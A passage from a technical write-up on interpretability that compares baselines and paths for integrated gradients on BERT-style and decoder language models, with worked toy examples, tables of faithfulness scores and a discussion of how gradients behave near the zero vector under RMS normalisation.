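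### Moving one word at a time

Enguehard's Sequential Integrated Gradients gives each word a baseline of its own. For word i, the baseline is the original text with that word masked and everything else left alone, including the markers. The path runs from the masked text to the full text, and only word i moves. Write x̄ⁱ for the text with word i masked, and m_j for entry j of the mask embedding. The score of the word adds up its entries:

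$$S_i = \sum_j (x_{ij} - m_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\bar{x}^i + \alpha(x - \bar{x}^i)\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}\,d\alpha = F(x) - F(\bar{x}^i)$$

The second equality is completeness applied to a single word. Before the method's final step, which divides all the scores in a text by the same number, a word's score is the change in the output when we mask that word, regardless of the path. We could compute this change by running the model twice, without any gradients.

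For a 200-word review, this would take 201 runs of the model. Enguehard instead computes gradients at 50 points for each word, and explaining BERT's predictions on 2,000 IMDB reviews took about five days on one graphics card. He recommends using fewer points for long texts. With ten points instead of 50, one of his quality measures on SST2 falls from 0.392 to 0.373. The exact word scores don't depend on the number of points, so the drop can only come from numerical error.

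The scores no longer sum to anything simple across the text. For example, the words in "not good" might have embeddings −1 and 2, with a mask embedding of 0 and a model that multiplies the two numbers. The output is −2. Masking either word changes it to 0, so each word scores −2. The scores sum to −4, although the output on the full text is only 2 lower than on the fully masked text. Ordinary integrated gradients would give each word −1, for a total of −2.

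Scores from a mask baseline measure how the output would change if one word were unknown and the rest stayed. They can mislead when the other words make the masked word easy to guess. One of Enguehard's example sentences describes a film that "may well put the nail in the coffin" of future adaptations. A model trained to fill gaps can probably recover "coffin" from the words around it, so masking it might hardly change the output, even if the model relies on the word when it's there.

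### Keeping the path near real words

Another line of work keeps a baseline for the whole text but changes the path from the baseline to the input. In *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, Sanyal and Ren (2021) replace the straight path with one that stays closer to the embeddings of actual words.

Their procedure starts at the word and works back towards the baseline. It picks a nearby word from the vocabulary as an anchor, then adjusts the anchor so that each of its entries lies between those of the original word and the baseline. Suppose the word is (2, 4), the baseline is (0, 0), the path has four steps, and the anchor is (1.5, 4.6). The first entry lies between 0 and 2 and stays. The second overshoots 4, so the procedure replaces it with the value a quarter of the way from 4 to 0, which is 3. The path goes through (1.5, 3), and the search continues from the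 anchor. One variant picks the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment, and the other picks the neighbour with the most entries already in range. The attribution adds up gradients times steps:

$$A_i \approx \sum_{k} \frac{\partial F(x^k)}{\partial x_i}\,\big(x_i^{k+1} - x_i^k\big)$$

Sanyal and Ren require the entries to move in one direction only, because they think the sum needs it. Enguehard shows that a more general form of the integral works without this restriction. Adjusting the points to satisfy it therefore isn't strictly necessary, and doing so moves them away from real words again.

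The experiments used BERT and the related models DistilBERT and RoBERTa on SST2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes, another set of film-review sentences. All the papers on these methods use three measures. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability after deleting the 20 per cent of words with the highest attributions, so a higher value is better. Sufficiency is the fall after keeping only those words, so a lower value is better. Log-odds is the change in log-probability after replacing the top words with padding, and it should be strongly negative. All three measures have flaws. They test the model on damaged text, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the choice of replacement can change the ranking of the methods. However, *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) got the same ranking for two model families after swapping zeros for padding.

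Sanyal and Ren kept padding as the baseline and changed only the path. For DistilBERT on SST2, the average distance from a point on the path to the nearest word fell from 0.344 to 0.227, and comprehensiveness rose from 0.248 to 0.310. The new method did better in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, all except RoBERTa on IMDB.

It is less clear whether closeness to real words explains the improvement. In one ablation, Sanyal and Ren drew the anchors at random from the vocabulary. On IMDB, log-odds still improved from −0.446 to −0.834, about nine tenths of the way to the −0.878 of the best careful search. They interpret this as support for staying near the vocabulary, but a random anchor needs heavy adjustment and may end up far from any word, so the gain could have another cause.

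Sinha Roy and Kundu noticed that the path can stray far from the straight line between word and baseline, because each anchor is chosen as a neighbour of the last one. Their Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients first marks evenly spaced points on that line, then looks for an anchor near each point and adjusts it as before. They also measured how far the sum of the attributions was from the difference in output. The median error was between 15 and 31 per cent, better than the 30 to 110 per cent for the 2021 method but still well above the 5 per cent customary for integrated gradients. For DistilBERT on SST2, they found a median error of 33 per cent with the 2021 method, whereas Sanyal and Ren had reported an average of 4.9 per cent, so the two papers almost certainly measured it differently.

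The uniform method looks clearly best on DistilBERT, with the highest comprehensiveness on all three datasets. On SST2 it scored 0.389, compared with 0.301 for the 2021 method and 0.248 for plain integrated gradients. In the same order, the scores were 0.365, 0.218 and 0.209 on IMDB, and 0.273, 0.245 and 0.208 on Rotten Tomatoes.

### Separating the path from the baseline

Sinha Roy and Kundu changed both the path and the baseline, so the gain could come from either or both. Their method uses the mask as its baseline, while the 2021 method in their comparison uses padding. Their plain integrated gradients evidently uses padding too, since its figures on SST2 exactly match Sanyal and Ren's padding results.

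Enguehard ran plain integrated gradients with the mask as the baseline on the same kinds of models. For DistilBERT, its comprehensiveness was 0.445 on SST2, 0.534 on IMDB and 0.341 on Rotten Tomatoes. These scores are all higher than the uniform method's, as are those for BERT. The IMDB comparison is loose because the samples of reviews differ. Still, there is no sign here that the uniform path improves on a straight line when both start from the mask.

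Enguehard also ran every method with both baselines, so the method or the baseline can be varied while the other stays fixed. The table shows comprehensiveness averaged over the three models.

| Method | Baseline | SST2 | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | padding | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Integrated gradients | mask | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Discretized | padding | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
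| Discretized | mask | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Sequential | padding | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Sequential | mask | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

Switching plain integrated gradients from padding to the mask roughly doubles its average score, from 0.19 to 0.39, and improves it in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The discretized path beats the straight line in all nine when the baseline is padding, but loses in all nine when it is the mask. So the 2021 finding was real but specific to padding, and bending the path helps when the straight line starts from a poor baseline.

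The gain from Enguehard's own sequential method, which moves one word at a time, also depends on the baseline. It raises average comprehensiveness over integrated gradients by 0.20 with padding, but by only 0.03 with the mask. He takes his results as evidence that preserving the meaning of the sentence matters, and with padding it clearly does. The baseline has little effect on the sequential method itself, which makes sense because a single padding token among real words disturbs the model much less than a whole text of padding.

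Comprehensiveness seems preferable to log-odds for this comparison. Gradient times input doesn't depend on the baseline token, so its scores should be the same in the mask and padding runs. Its comprehensiveness is nearly the same, but its log-odds for BERT on Rotten Tomatoes is −0.438 in the mask runs and −0.806 in the padding runs. Perhaps the token that replaces words when computing log-odds changed along with the baseline. That wouldn't affect comprehensiveness, which deletes words instead.

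*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) ran a similar experiment on 500 photographs, testing three paths from each of three baselines: a black image, an image of the average colour, and a blurred copy. On its measure of quality, where higher is better, the straight line scored 0.16 from black, 0.27 from the average and 0.30 from the blurred copy. The paper's own path, which adds coarse structure before fine detail, varied only between 0.31 and 0.35. As in the earlier experiment, the straight line was the most sensitive to the choice of baseline, and the average need not be worse than zero.

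### All four on one model

*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* compared the four substitutes on BERTAgent, a model based on RoBERTa that scores how strongly a text expresses agency, the drive to set goals and pursue them. Scores can be positive or negative, so zero is a natural neutral point. The baselines kept the markers and padding and replaced everything else. The test texts were 1,600 tweets about Covid-19, 1,500 sentences from IMDB, 1,335 sentences from women's accounts of verbal aggression, and 300 very short tweets. Each path had 300 steps.

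The choice of baseline made little difference to comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The mask did slightly worse than the others on both measures in all four datasets, a difference the study reports as statistically significant. Zeros, padding and the average were practically equal.

The outputs at the baselines differed more. A text of masks gave much the same output at every length, and the output for a text of zero vectors was consistently closer to neutral. Padding and the average embedding gave a peak for very short texts and high values for long ones, with the average highest. Their outputs were closer to zero than the zero vector's only between 10 and 20 tokens. The mask had the smallest numerical error, and the zero vector's was slightly larger. On balance, the study chose the zero vector.

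It also tried the sequential method from a zero baseline. This took 4.7 seconds per short tweet, compared with 0.45 for ordinary integrated gradients. It improved only comprehensiveness, and only for texts of up to about ten tokens. Three psychologists judged the zero-baseline attributions for 178 texts and mostly agreed that the highlighted words carried agency, with false alarms in about a fifth of the texts. They didn't see attributions from the other baselines.

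This is hard to reconcile with Enguehard, who found the mask far better than padding on RoBERTa as well as the other models, so the type of network can't explain the difference. The ranking method may explain it. The 2025 study removes words in order of the absolute size of their attributions. As the toy table showed, a baseline whose output is off-centre shifts all the attributions in one direction, which can reorder them by size without changing their signed order. BERTAgent's output on masks is steady but not zero, which would produce such a shift, but padding and the average should then have the same problem, at least on long texts. Another possible explanation, which Bastings and colleagues gave for LIME, is that fine-tuning affects how well a classifier still handles the mask. That effect can differ between two models that both started as RoBERTa.

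## How can one tell whether a baseline is a good one?

Most papers judge attributions by removing the highest-scoring words from the text and running the model again. They do this because completeness holds for every baseline, so it can't show which one is better. Completeness is only a check that the scores were calculated correctly, and it misses errors that cancel out, such as one word's score being 0.3 too high and another's 0.3 too low.

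### Three scores for one short review

Let p(x) be the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full text x, and let T be the set of words with the highest attributions. The three measures from the previous section are then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } T)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(\text{only } T)$$

$$\text{log-odds} = \log \frac{p(x \text{ without } T)}{p(x)}$$

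As before, comprehensiveness should be high and the other two low. (The name log-odds is misleading, since the formula compares two probabilities and contains no odds.)

For example, a model could represent the review "great fun" with the embeddings x₁ = 1 for "great" and x₂ = 2 for "fun", compute the score 3x₁ + x₂ − 3, and turn it into a probability of "positive" with the logistic function. The score is 2 and the probability is 0.88. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives "great" 3 and "fun" 2, so "great" is the top word. Replacing "great" with a zero vector lowers the score to −1 and the probability to 0.27, so comprehensiveness is 0.88 − 0.27 = 0.61 and log-odds is about −1.2. Replacing only "fun" gives a score of 0 and a probability of 0.50, so sufficiency is 0.88 − 0.50 = 0.38.

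Papers remove words in different ways, so their scores are rarely comparable. Sanyal and Ren remove the top 20 per cent of words, while Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, combine several percentages up to 50 and always replace the removed words with a mask token.

### When the test shares the baseline's assumption

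The example had to replace "great" with something, and the zero vector it used is also one of the baselines we want to judge. Suppose the mask token's embedding is 1, as before. With a mask baseline, "great" gets 3 × (1 − 1) = 0 and "fun" gets 1, so "fun" becomes the top word. The table gives the comprehensiveness of the zero and mask baselines under three replacements, with the padding embedding again set to −2.

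| Replacement in the test | Zero baseline (removes "great") | Mask baseline (removes "fun") |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Mask token | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Padding | 0.88 | 0.76 |

A test that replaces tokens and measures the drop in score favours the baseline that matches its replacement, whether that is zeros or the mask token. In a linear model with weights w, a baseline b gives a token with embedding e the attribution w(e − b), and replacing e with r lowers the score by w(e − r). The two are equal when r equals b, so the attribution matches the test result exactly. Replacing tokens with padding still has to favour either the zero or the mask baseline, even though padding resembles neither here.

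Real networks aren't linear, so the advantage is less exact, but people have noticed it there too. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method which scores features by zeroing them should in theory set the upper bound on a deletion test that measures the change in probability. Interactions between words could still upset this when the test deletes several at once. The paper instead counts how often the predicted class flips, and says this should weaken the advantage. In the image experiments of *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, the blurred baseline did especially well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, proposes a new uninformative baseline and an ablation test that incorporates it. A good result there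 is hard to interpret because the test uses the same baseline it is meant to evaluate.

Two results from the previous section are less exposed to this problem. Enguehard computed comprehensiveness scores by deleting words, which resembles neither masking nor padding. Bastings and colleagues didn't need to replace any words to compute precision because they knew which words they had planted.

### Texts the model has never seen

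A review with half its words missing is out of distribution. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, disagree with the usual complaint that we therefore can't tell whether the output changed because information disappeared or because the text became strange. They argue that for one fixed model the cause is clear, since replacing the words changed the output.

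Their own objection is that the model's output on the baseline may not reflect what it learned from data, as people expect an attribution to do. Suppose BERT learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary, and we explain a prediction by masking the word. We are always comparing the prediction with the output on a lone mask token, which never appeared in the sentiment data. That output depends largely on the random starting weights and the training settings, and so does any attribution or test score that uses it.

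Hase and colleagues then compared five ways of removing tokens. They trained BERT and RoBERTa with ten random seeds on SST2 and on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, and removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens at random. Accuracy fell least when they hid tokens with the attention mask or replaced them with mask tokens. For BERT on SST2, accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zero vectors than with mask tokens. For RoBERTa on SST2, it was up to 4.72 points lower when they deleted tokens than when they hid them. The fifth method used a language model to fill in the missing words and averaged the predictions over the different completions. Its accuracy was regularly more than 10 points below that of the best method.

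They treat accuracy as a sign of how familiar the damaged text is to the model. The result for guessed words makes me doubt that accuracy measures only this, because guessed words should produce the most natural sentences. A wrong guess, such as "good" for "bad", also lowers accuracy by adding false evidence.

The test scores changed when Hase and colleagues trained models on damaged texts as well as whole ones. On SNLI with ordinary models, Anchors, a method that looks for a few words that fix the prediction, had a sufficiency of 11.9 points against 20.0 for LIME (lower is better). With the retrained models, LIME did better, at 27.1 against 31.0 for Anchors. Trying random sets of words and keeping the best one also beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. This should worry anyone who relies on these scores, because a method can evidently do well by searching for whatever the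 model reacts to in damaged texts.

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) greatly raised a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or explanations on ordinary test inputs. This works because extracted words, the texts left without them, and complete texts tend to look different from one another, so the model's outputs on the first two can change while its outputs on complete texts stay the same.

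Later comparisons suggest that the replacement matters most among close competitors. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) tested explanations of a model for breast MRI scans. The same two methods ranked highest under every replacement, but which of them was first depended on the replacement. *Back to the Baseline* reaches a stronger conclusion, that such rankings are highly sensitive to the replacement. For text, the scores of two baselines often differ by a few hundredths, so even the milder effect can change which one ranks higher.

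*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) calls for testing all methods on identical perturbations. That makes the comparison consistent, but the "great fun" table also uses identical perturbations for both baselines in each row, and the winner still changes. *Learn to Rank* (2026), a paper on image attribution, averages its scores over black, mean-colour and blurred replacements. The average depends less on any one replacement, but showing the three results separately would be more useful.

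### Defining neutrality by the output

If no input is obviously empty, we could start from the output instead. Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, argues that the question being asked should determine the baseline. He asks why the model gives this output rather than its unconditional prediction, the one it would give without information about the particular case. He computes Shapley values against a localised part of the observed data instead of the usual full training sample or random subset.

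Hentschel's proposal for integrated gradients, from June 2026, takes the unconditional class probabilities as the neutral prediction. If 80 per cent of reviews are positive, the neutral probability of "positive" is 0.8. Many inputs produce the neutral prediction, so he averages integrated gradients over them. With n such baselines and a neutral output of p̄, the attribution is

$$A_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathrm{IG}_i\big(x;\, x'^{(j)}\big), \qquad F\big(x'^{(j)}\big) = \bar p \ \text{ for every } j$$

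By completeness, these attributions sum to F(x) − p̄. He claims that other baselines bring extra information into the explanation, and for the total this is easy to confirm. Any baseline x′ gives

$$F(x) - F(x') = \big[F(x) - \bar p\,\big] + \big[\,\bar p - F(x')\big]$$

The second bracket does not depend on the input x. In the earlier toy model, F = 2x₁ + 2x₂, the review with "fun" at 2 and "slow" at −1 scores 2. If positive and negative reviews are equally common, the neutral score is 0. The padding baseline scores −8, so 8 of the 10 points it distributes among the words come only from the difference between padding's score and the neutral score.

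The individual words are another matter, as the baseline (1, −1) showed earlier. All four baselines below have a neutral score of 0.

| Baseline | Attribution of "fun" | Attribution of "slow" |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4 | −2 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | 6 | −4 |
| (3, −3) | −2 | 4 |

Averaging the first three rows gives "fun" 4 and "slow" −2. Replacing (−1, 1) with (3, −3) changes the averages to 1.3 and 0.7, which makes "slow" positive. The neutral output determines the total but not how it is divided between the words, so the user still needs a rule for choosing and weighting neutral inputs.

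The baseline (3, −3) also shows that an input with strong sentiment can produce a neutral output. It represents a strongly positive word followed by a strongly negative one, and the score is zero because the two cancel. I expect this to be common with real text. A good sentiment classifier scores most reviews as clearly positive or negative, so the few with a neutral output will often contain plenty of both praise and criticism.

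The right neutral point also depends on the question. If 80 per cent of reviews are positive, a baseline at the class frequencies, 0.8, suits someone who asks why this review scored higher than usual. Someone who asks why the model chose "positive" over "negative" may prefer a baseline at 0.5, because the base rate is part of what they want explained.

### Expected gradients

Expected gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues, also averages over many baselines, but it draws them from a distribution D without requiring each one to be neutral. The distribution is often the training data:

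$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

In practice, the computer picks a random baseline x′ and a random point α on the path from it to the input, computes the gradient there, multiplies it by the difference between the input and the baseline, and repeats. The attribution is the average of these products. A word or pixel that equals one baseline will differ from most of the others, which reduces the problem of black pixels getting zero attribution against a black baseline. The average takes longer to converge because the samples have to cover the baselines as well as the path.

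The attributions sum to the output on x minus the average output on the baselines. If the baselines come from the training data and the model's average probabilities match the class frequencies, that average is Hentschel's neutral prediction. But the output on each individual baseline may be far from the average. For example, the model may output a probability of 0.95 on half of the baselines and 0.05 on the other half, which averages to a neutral 0.5.

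The same cancelling can happen to a word. In the toy model, "slow" has the embedding −1. Suppose one baseline replaces it with "dull", which has −3, and another with "gripping", which has 1. The attribution of "slow" is 2 × (−1 + 3) = 4 against the first and 2 × (−1 − 1) = −4 against the second. The average is 0, so the word seems not to matter, although it made a large difference in both comparisons. Reporting the spread across baselines, or averaging over positive and negative baselines separately, would reveal this.

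### Exam questions as baselines

*XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) applies expected gradients to two language models that answer four-option medical exam questions. The models are random-set classifiers, which can assign probability to a group of answers without dividing it among them. If a model gives 0.1 to B, 0.1 to C and 0.8 to "B or C", the probability of C is between 0.1 and 0.9. The width of this interval, 0.8, is meant to measure the model's uncertainty about C, and the attributions explain that width.

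Achara and colleagues used other exam questions, with their answer options, as baselines. This avoids a difficulty that *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* raises, which is that models that write text from left to right never learned to read zeros or padding as missing information. For SmolLM3-3B, they used 256 reference prompts and 512 samples. For Llama-2-7B, they averaged the attributions from three collections, each with 1,024 prompts and 1,024 samples. This gives about two sampled points per prompt for SmolLM3-3B and one for Llama-2-7B, whereas ordinary integrated gradients usually needs at least 20 steps on a single path. The average may be accurate, but there are too few points per prompt for a reliable attribution against any one question.

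To test the ranking, they set the embedding of the highest-ranked token to zero and did the same with 20 randomly drawn tokens. On 100 questions per model, zeroing the top token changed the width by 0.038 more than zeroing the random ones for SmolLM3 and by 0.045 more for Llama, and both confidence intervals exclude zero. The zero embedding differs from the baselines, so the test avoids the circularity described above. However, it shows only that the ranking is better than chance, because they didn't compare it with rankings from other baselines.

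A smaller experiment on four pairs of invented medical cases provides more evidence about accuracy. Achara and colleagues repeated each calculation with a different number of samples and compared the results.

| Baseline | Rank correlation | Gap between sum and difference in width | Relative change in values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | 0.995 | 0.065 | 16% |
| Matched prompt | 1.000 | 0.014 | 4% |
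| Zero vectors | 0.984 | 0.643 | 34% |

These are medians. The ranking of tokens can be stable even when the attribution values are badly wrong. The order of the tokens hardly changed in any row, but with zero vectors the attributions missed their required total by 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The matched prompts revealed a problem that more sampling would not fix. In each pair, only one prompt contained a decisive test result, so the two differed in length. Achara and colleagues aligned the shorter prompt with the longer one, filled the gaps with padding, and ran it with the longer prompt's attention mask and positions. In the first pair, adding the test result lowered the width by 0.479 when the model processed both prompts normally, but raised it by 0.003 when the shorter prompt was aligned. More precise integrated gradients then gave attributions that summed to 0.003, matching this altered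 difference to about one part in a hundred thousand of the scale. Completeness therefore held almost perfectly, but for the altered comparison instead of the intended one. In the other three pairs, alignment shrank the drop in width from 0.54 to 0.16, from 0.63 to 0.43 and from 0.62 to 0.08. Four invented cases can't show how common this is, but the main experiment also cuts or pads its reference prompts to fit.

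### Checks to run before trusting a baseline

The easiest check is to run the model on the baseline, using the same length and attention mask as in the attribution. The outputs for texts made only of masks or padding, reported above, varied a lot with length, so one baseline may be good for long reviews and poor for short ones. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) describes a classifier that averages over all token positions before classifying, and it did not give a uniform output for either an empty or a fully masked sequence. If the baseline is a real text, the user can check it by running it once normally and once as prepared for the attribution. If the two outputs differ greatly, the attributions will explain the difference from the wrong baseline output.

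The next check is to compute attributions with two or three baselines, adding steps until the values settle, and compare the token rankings. Signed scores are best for ranking, since an off-centre baseline can reorder absolute ones. If a word ranks first with zeros, masks and an average embedding, the claim that it matters doesn't depend on which of the three is used. If its rank changes, as that of "great" did in the small example, any statement about the word has to name the baseline. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because these three baselines all fill every position with the same vector and may share a fault.

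A removal test should use at least one replacement that none of the competing baselines resembles. Hiding tokens with the attention mask is a good candidate, and it leaves the positions of the other words unchanged. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) does this with language models. Removing the same number of random words shows how much of the effect comes from damaging the text at all. If different replacements favor different baselines, the test hasn't found a better baseline, and the user has to choose one based on the comparison they want to make.

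## What can be done for models that never learned a mask token?

BERT-type models offer the mask token as a baseline because their training includes filling gaps. Decoder models, the kind behind most chatbots, learn from a different task. They predict each token from the tokens before it, and training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p\big(x^i \mid x^1, \ldots, x^{i-1}\big)$$

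A model that never learned a mask token reads a real token at every position, so its vocabulary needs no symbol for a gap. It hardly needs padding either, because developers usually join documents end to end to fill each training sequence.

Steerling-8B, the model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, reuses an existing tokenizer of about 100,000 tokens. The tokenizer had an end-of-text token but no padding or mask token, so the developers had to add both.

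Many decoder models, including the Qwen2.5 family, use the end-of-text token as padding. This is harmless while the attention mask hides the padding, but in a baseline the token is visible and still marks the end of a document. In training, the text after this token is usually unrelated to the text before it, which encourages the model to disregard the earlier text. If five of these tokens replace "plot is fun but confusing", the model receives a row of document boundaries instead of a sentence with five missing words. *Jacobian Scopes* also warns that start and end markers can act as attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of the attention regardless of the text's content.

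### What happens near the zero vector

Without a usable filler token, people often fall back on the zero vector. Many decoders use RMS normalisation, the simpler normalisation without an offset described earlier, which divides a vector by the root mean square (RMS) of its entries before a block of the network reads it. Leaving out the learned scale, a vector h with d entries becomes

$$N(h) = \frac{h}{\rho}, \qquad \rho = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\lVert h \rVert^2 + \varepsilon}$$

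where ε is a tiny constant. On the path from zero to a token embedding e, the vector at point α is αe. If r is the RMS of e, then

$$N(\alpha e) = \frac{\alpha e}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 r^2 + \varepsilon}} \approx \frac{e}{r} \qquad \text{as long as } \alpha r \text{ is much larger than } \sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

The α cancels, so the block reads almost the same vector at a tenth of the path as at the end.

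The gradient does depend on α. Let g be the gradient of the block's output with respect to the normalised vector. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to h is

$$\frac{1}{\rho}\left(I - \frac{h h^\top}{d\rho^2}\right) g$$

The bracket removes nearly all of the gradient that points along h, because making h longer hardly changes N(h). The factor 1/ρ is about 1/(αr), so the rest of the gradient doubles each time α halves, until ε dominates ρ and the factor levels off at 1/√ε.

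For example, take the embedding (1, −1) with ε = 0.0001, and a block that simply outputs the first entry of the normalised vector.

| α | Output | Gradient, first entry | Gradient, second entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.981 | 10.2 | 9.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.707 | 53.0 | 17.7 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Ninety-eight per cent of the increase in the output occurs in the first twentieth of the path. The effect on the attribution depends on how the user combines the entries into one score per token.

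To add up the entries, we multiply the gradients by 1 and −1 and sum the products, which nearly cancel everywhere except close to zero. Completeness requires a total of 1, and almost all of it comes from the short steep stretch at the start, which evenly spaced steps mostly miss. The sum is 0.05 with 20 steps, 0.23 with 50, 0.83 with 300 and 0.95 with 1,000. The usual 20 to 300 steps would therefore fail here, although a completeness check would expose the failure. This may be why the zero-vector attributions of Achara and colleagues, also for decoder models, fell so far from their required total. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, from September 2026, still uses the zero baseline with 50 steps.

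If we instead score each token by the length of its attribution vector, positive and negative values don't cancel, so the large gradients count in full. In the example, more than half of the average gradient comes from the first tenth of the path. The score then mostly reflects how the model responds to embeddings at less than a tenth of their normal length, which did not occur in training.

This problem is milder in real decoders for two reasons. First, a block adds its result to the vector it received before normalisation, so some of the shrinking does reach the later blocks. Second, ε matters sooner when embeddings are short. The longest ordinary token embeddings reported earlier for OLMoE-1B-7B had a length of 0.60. With 2,048 entries and ε = 0.00001, which are ordinary settings for a decoder, such an embedding has an RMS of 0.013, only about four times √ε. The factor 1/ρ could then grow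 about fourfold on the way to zero, compared with a hundredfold in the example. The zero baseline should therefore do more harm in some models than in others.

### Gradients along the path in a real model

An appendix to *Jacobian Scopes* looks at these gradients in LLaMA-3.2, a family of small decoder models from Meta. In its example, the model predicts that a person is "liberal", and the plain gradient at the real input picks out the word "Columbia". Integrated gradients from a zero baseline shifts much of the credit to the first tokens of the text and obscures "Columbia".

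To help explain this, the appendix plots the length of each token's gradient at several points on the path. About 1 per cent of the way from zero, the gradients are large and concentrated overwhelmingly on the earliest tokens, falling roughly exponentially with position. Further along, function words such as "and" often have the largest gradients. At the end of the path, the plot necessarily matches the plain gradient.

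The calculation for one block predicts the large gradients near zero, but it doesn't explain why the early tokens get most of them. The appendix attributes this to attention sinks. The result also comes from a single example. "Columbia" looks like the right answer to a reader, but nobody planted the word, so we can't be certain that the model relied on it.

### An ablation test on six models

*Jacobian Scopes* also provides a larger test, with two models each from the LLaMA-3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 families. The test used 1,000 passages from each of two datasets, LAMBADA and IWSLT2017. LAMBADA consists of story passages whose last word is hard to guess without the whole passage. IWSLT2017 has German sentences from TED talks followed by English translations, and the model has to predict the last word of the translation.

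For every passage, each method ranked the tokens by their influence on the correct last word. The test then replaced the top 5, 10 and 20 per cent of tokens with zero vectors and measured how far the log-probability of that word fell. The final score combines the three drops, and more negative is better. Integrated gradients used a zero baseline and 20 steps, starting at α = 0.05, and scored each token by the length of its attribution vector.

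| Model | LAMBADA, integrated gradients | LAMBADA, input times gradient | IWSLT2017, integrated gradients | IWSLT2017, input times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | −1.19 | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | −0.69 | −1.12 | −0.61 | −0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −1.71 | −1.72 | −1.36 | −1.35 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.12 | −1.11 |
| Gemma-3 1B | −0.69 | −1.56 | −0.87 | −1.36 |
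| Gemma-3 4B | −1.50 | −1.70 | −1.34 | −1.17 |

Random rankings scored between −0.18 and −0.42, so every method found something.

The two methods in the table differ only in the path. Input times gradient is integrated gradients from zero with a single step, and both score a token by a vector length. Any gap between them therefore comes from the other 19 gradients. They make the ranking clearly worse in six of the twelve combinations, change it by at most 0.01 in five, and improve it in one. These losses are stronger evidence against integrating from zero because the test also removes tokens by zeroing them, which should favour a zero baseline if it favours anything.

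The exception is Gemma-3 4B on IWSLT2017, where integrated gradients scored best of all the methods. *Jacobian Scopes* suggests that Gemma's mixture of local and global attention may respond differently to path methods. But it says the whole Gemma-3 family has this mixture, and integrating along the path worsened results more on Gemma-3 1B than in any other case.

A second run of the test casts more doubt on the exception. It replaced the top tokens with visible padding instead of zeros, using a dedicated padding token for LLaMA and Gemma and the end-of-text token for Qwen. The choice for Qwen is odd, because the paper cites attention sinks as its reason for avoiding end markers as fillers. On Gemma-3 4B and IWSLT2017, integrated gradients now scored −0.42, input times gradient −0.43, and the best method in the test −0.48. So the lead in the first run may have come from using zeros in both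 the baseline and the test.

The rerun also eliminated the large losses on Gemma-3 1B, where the two methods scored −0.81 and −0.80 on LAMBADA. This is weak evidence for integrated gradients, because random tokens already scored −0.63 and the test barely separated the methods. Across all twelve combinations, the path still made the ranking worse in the four that involve LLaMA, including −0.77 against −1.32 for the 3B model on LAMBADA, and made no real difference in the other eight. The evidence against the path from zero is therefore strong for LLaMA and weaker for the other two families. The path did not help any family under both replacements.

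### Zero vectors and mean embeddings in training

Further evidence comes from a study of memorisation rather than attribution. In *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained decoder models repeatedly on small collections of mathematics and code, blanking out random input tokens to stop the models from memorising the texts. They first filled the blanks with zero vectors, but the gradients frequently exploded, sometimes to infinity. The explosions stopped when they used the average of the whole embedding table instead.

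These are gradients with respect to the model's weights, whereas attributions use gradients with respect to the input. Wang and colleagues don't trace the cause, but a training gradient passes back through the same normalisation, and the factor 1/ρ is largest where a vector is close to zero.

This suggests that the average embedding is a safer baseline for decoders if it lies far from zero. In the earlier vocabulary of "good" and "bad", the average was (0, 1), and every vector on the path from there to either word is at least as long as the average. If the words were (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the average would be (0, 0), which is the same as the zero baseline. A user can check for this by comparing the length of the average embedding with the length of typical token embeddings. Even a long average only removes the extreme gradients and doesn't give the baseline a meaning.

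### Training a model with a mask token from the start

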